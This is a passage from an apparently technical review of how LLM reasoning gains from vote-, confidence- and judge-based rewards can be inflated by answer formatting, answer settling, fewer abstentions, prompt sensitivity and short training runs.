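| "Answer:" line only | 18.6% | 85.0% | +66.4 |
| Boxed answers too | 78.2% | 85.7% | +7.6 |
| Equivalent expressions | 96.4% | 93.0% | −3.4 |

The same training can appear to produce a large gain, a modest gain or a small loss, depending on which checker scores it. The third checker missed some correct answers that the trained model had written without a box. A fourth, which accepts answers with or without a box, gave scores 3.2 points higher than the third after training and at most 0.7 points higher before, so accuracy had hardly changed.

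The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but the original model usually put its answer in a box, as it had learned to do in earlier training. Switching to the requested format shouldn't count as better reasoning. Intuitor's largest gain on GSM8K may also come from a change in format.

A model's accuracy can also rise because it more consistently gives an answer that already appears among its samples. Suppose that on 100 questions, a model's single response is right 30 times, its most common answer is right 45 times, and at least one of its many samples is right 60 times. Training that only makes the model give its most common answer more often can raise the single-response score to 45 without changing the other two. If its most common answer is also right more often, the model has become better at choosing among its answers. If more questions get at least one right answer, that suggests the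 model can solve problems it couldn't before, provided the extra right answers don't come from guessing or better formatting.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how training changed models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, on the 2024 AIME. DeepScaleR, which learned from checked answers, gained 9.0 points in pass@1 but only 0.6 in pass@5 and 0.2 in pass@10. This is what we would expect if training made the model more often give answers it could already reach. A model that learned to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 gained 5.7, 10.9 and 13.5 points on the same three measures, which looks more like new ability. DeepScaleR did gain 2.2 points in pass@10 on the 2025 AIME, but that is less than the value of one problem.

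The best evidence that training on votes does more than make a model settle on its most common answers comes from He and colleagues. Their trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with one response than the original did with a vote of 1,024. But answers that the checker can't read are left out of the vote, so better formatting could still explain the result. That model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. Wilson and colleagues' run suggests settling, since training on votes raised majority accuracy much less than training on true answers did.

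Scores can also rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. Tu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-14B on factual questions. The instruction-tuned version left 1,136 questions unanswered, and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 102. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. If the second version got a tenth of the extra 1,034 questions right, it would gain about 103 correct answers and 931 wrong ones, and its score would rise on a test that counted only correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 also left fewer questions unanswered than the model it was built from, but accuracy on the questions both models attempted rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

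Rewards based on majority vote or confidence scores don't reinforce answers like "I don't know" when most of a model's samples are confident guesses. Studies of these rewards would be more informative if they reported how often the model declined to answer.

### Programming and open-ended work

Programming is a useful test of whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks, because the results can still be measured by running tests. Intuitor reported the most striking result, that rewarding a model's confidence in mathematics also improved its programming. But the model's starting score was low, so the gain may have come from learning to write programs in the expected form. Models trained with Intuitor also later collapsed, which is another reason for caution. JURY-RL's gains extended beyond mathematics too, but its rewards came from a proof checker as well as from votes.

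For open-ended work, some of the best evidence comes from training a model with a judge and then testing it on questions with an answer key, as Fan and Yoon did with biomedical questions. But such questions test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could improve on them while getting worse at writing letters. Reasoning training can also make models follow instructions less reliably, especially in long responses, according to several studies that Tu and colleagues cite.

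Tu and colleagues report that when a model judges the results, small changes to its prompt, such as the order of the options or the placement of instructions, can move scores by as much as the gains that papers claim. They recommend scoring the same responses with several versions of the prompt and reporting the spread. This would show how much the scores depend on the prompt, but it would not detect a bias that all the versions share.

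Blind evaluation by experts would be more convincing but is rare. The researchers who developed Meta's method made the blind comparisons themselves. Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's contest proofs, but its training also relied on human grading, so the result is weak evidence about training without it. Neither test covers the advice, letters and essays that people often ask a model to write.

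### Small models and short runs

Most of the experiments on votes, confidence and self-checking used models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger exceptions include TTRL's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, rubric training at 27 and 32 billion, and the Claude assistant that Wen and colleagues trained on coherent labels. The reported gains could be larger or smaller in bigger models. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from random rewards, and suggest that larger ones have more knowledge for such rewards to bring out. A larger model might therefore gain more from a poor reward, and its developers could more easily mistake that gain for evidence that the reward works.

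Gains from short runs are also hard to interpret. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every reward in *Spurious Rewards* produced a significant gain within 50 steps. Wilson and colleagues' vote run lasted fewer steps than that, as did the early gains that *No Free Lunch* reports from confidence. With so few steps, a control run is needed to tell a useful reward from a random one, and a rising score doesn't show whether the model will later collapse.

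Some of the better evidence that training can add new ability comes from longer runs, but those runs used reliable rewards. Tu and colleagues cite work in which prolonged training on checkable tasks led models to solutions that the original model didn't reach by sampling. The Nemotron model whose scores held up when Tu and colleagues retested it came from that work. By contrast, the longest run by He and colleagues that used votes as the reward ended in collapse.
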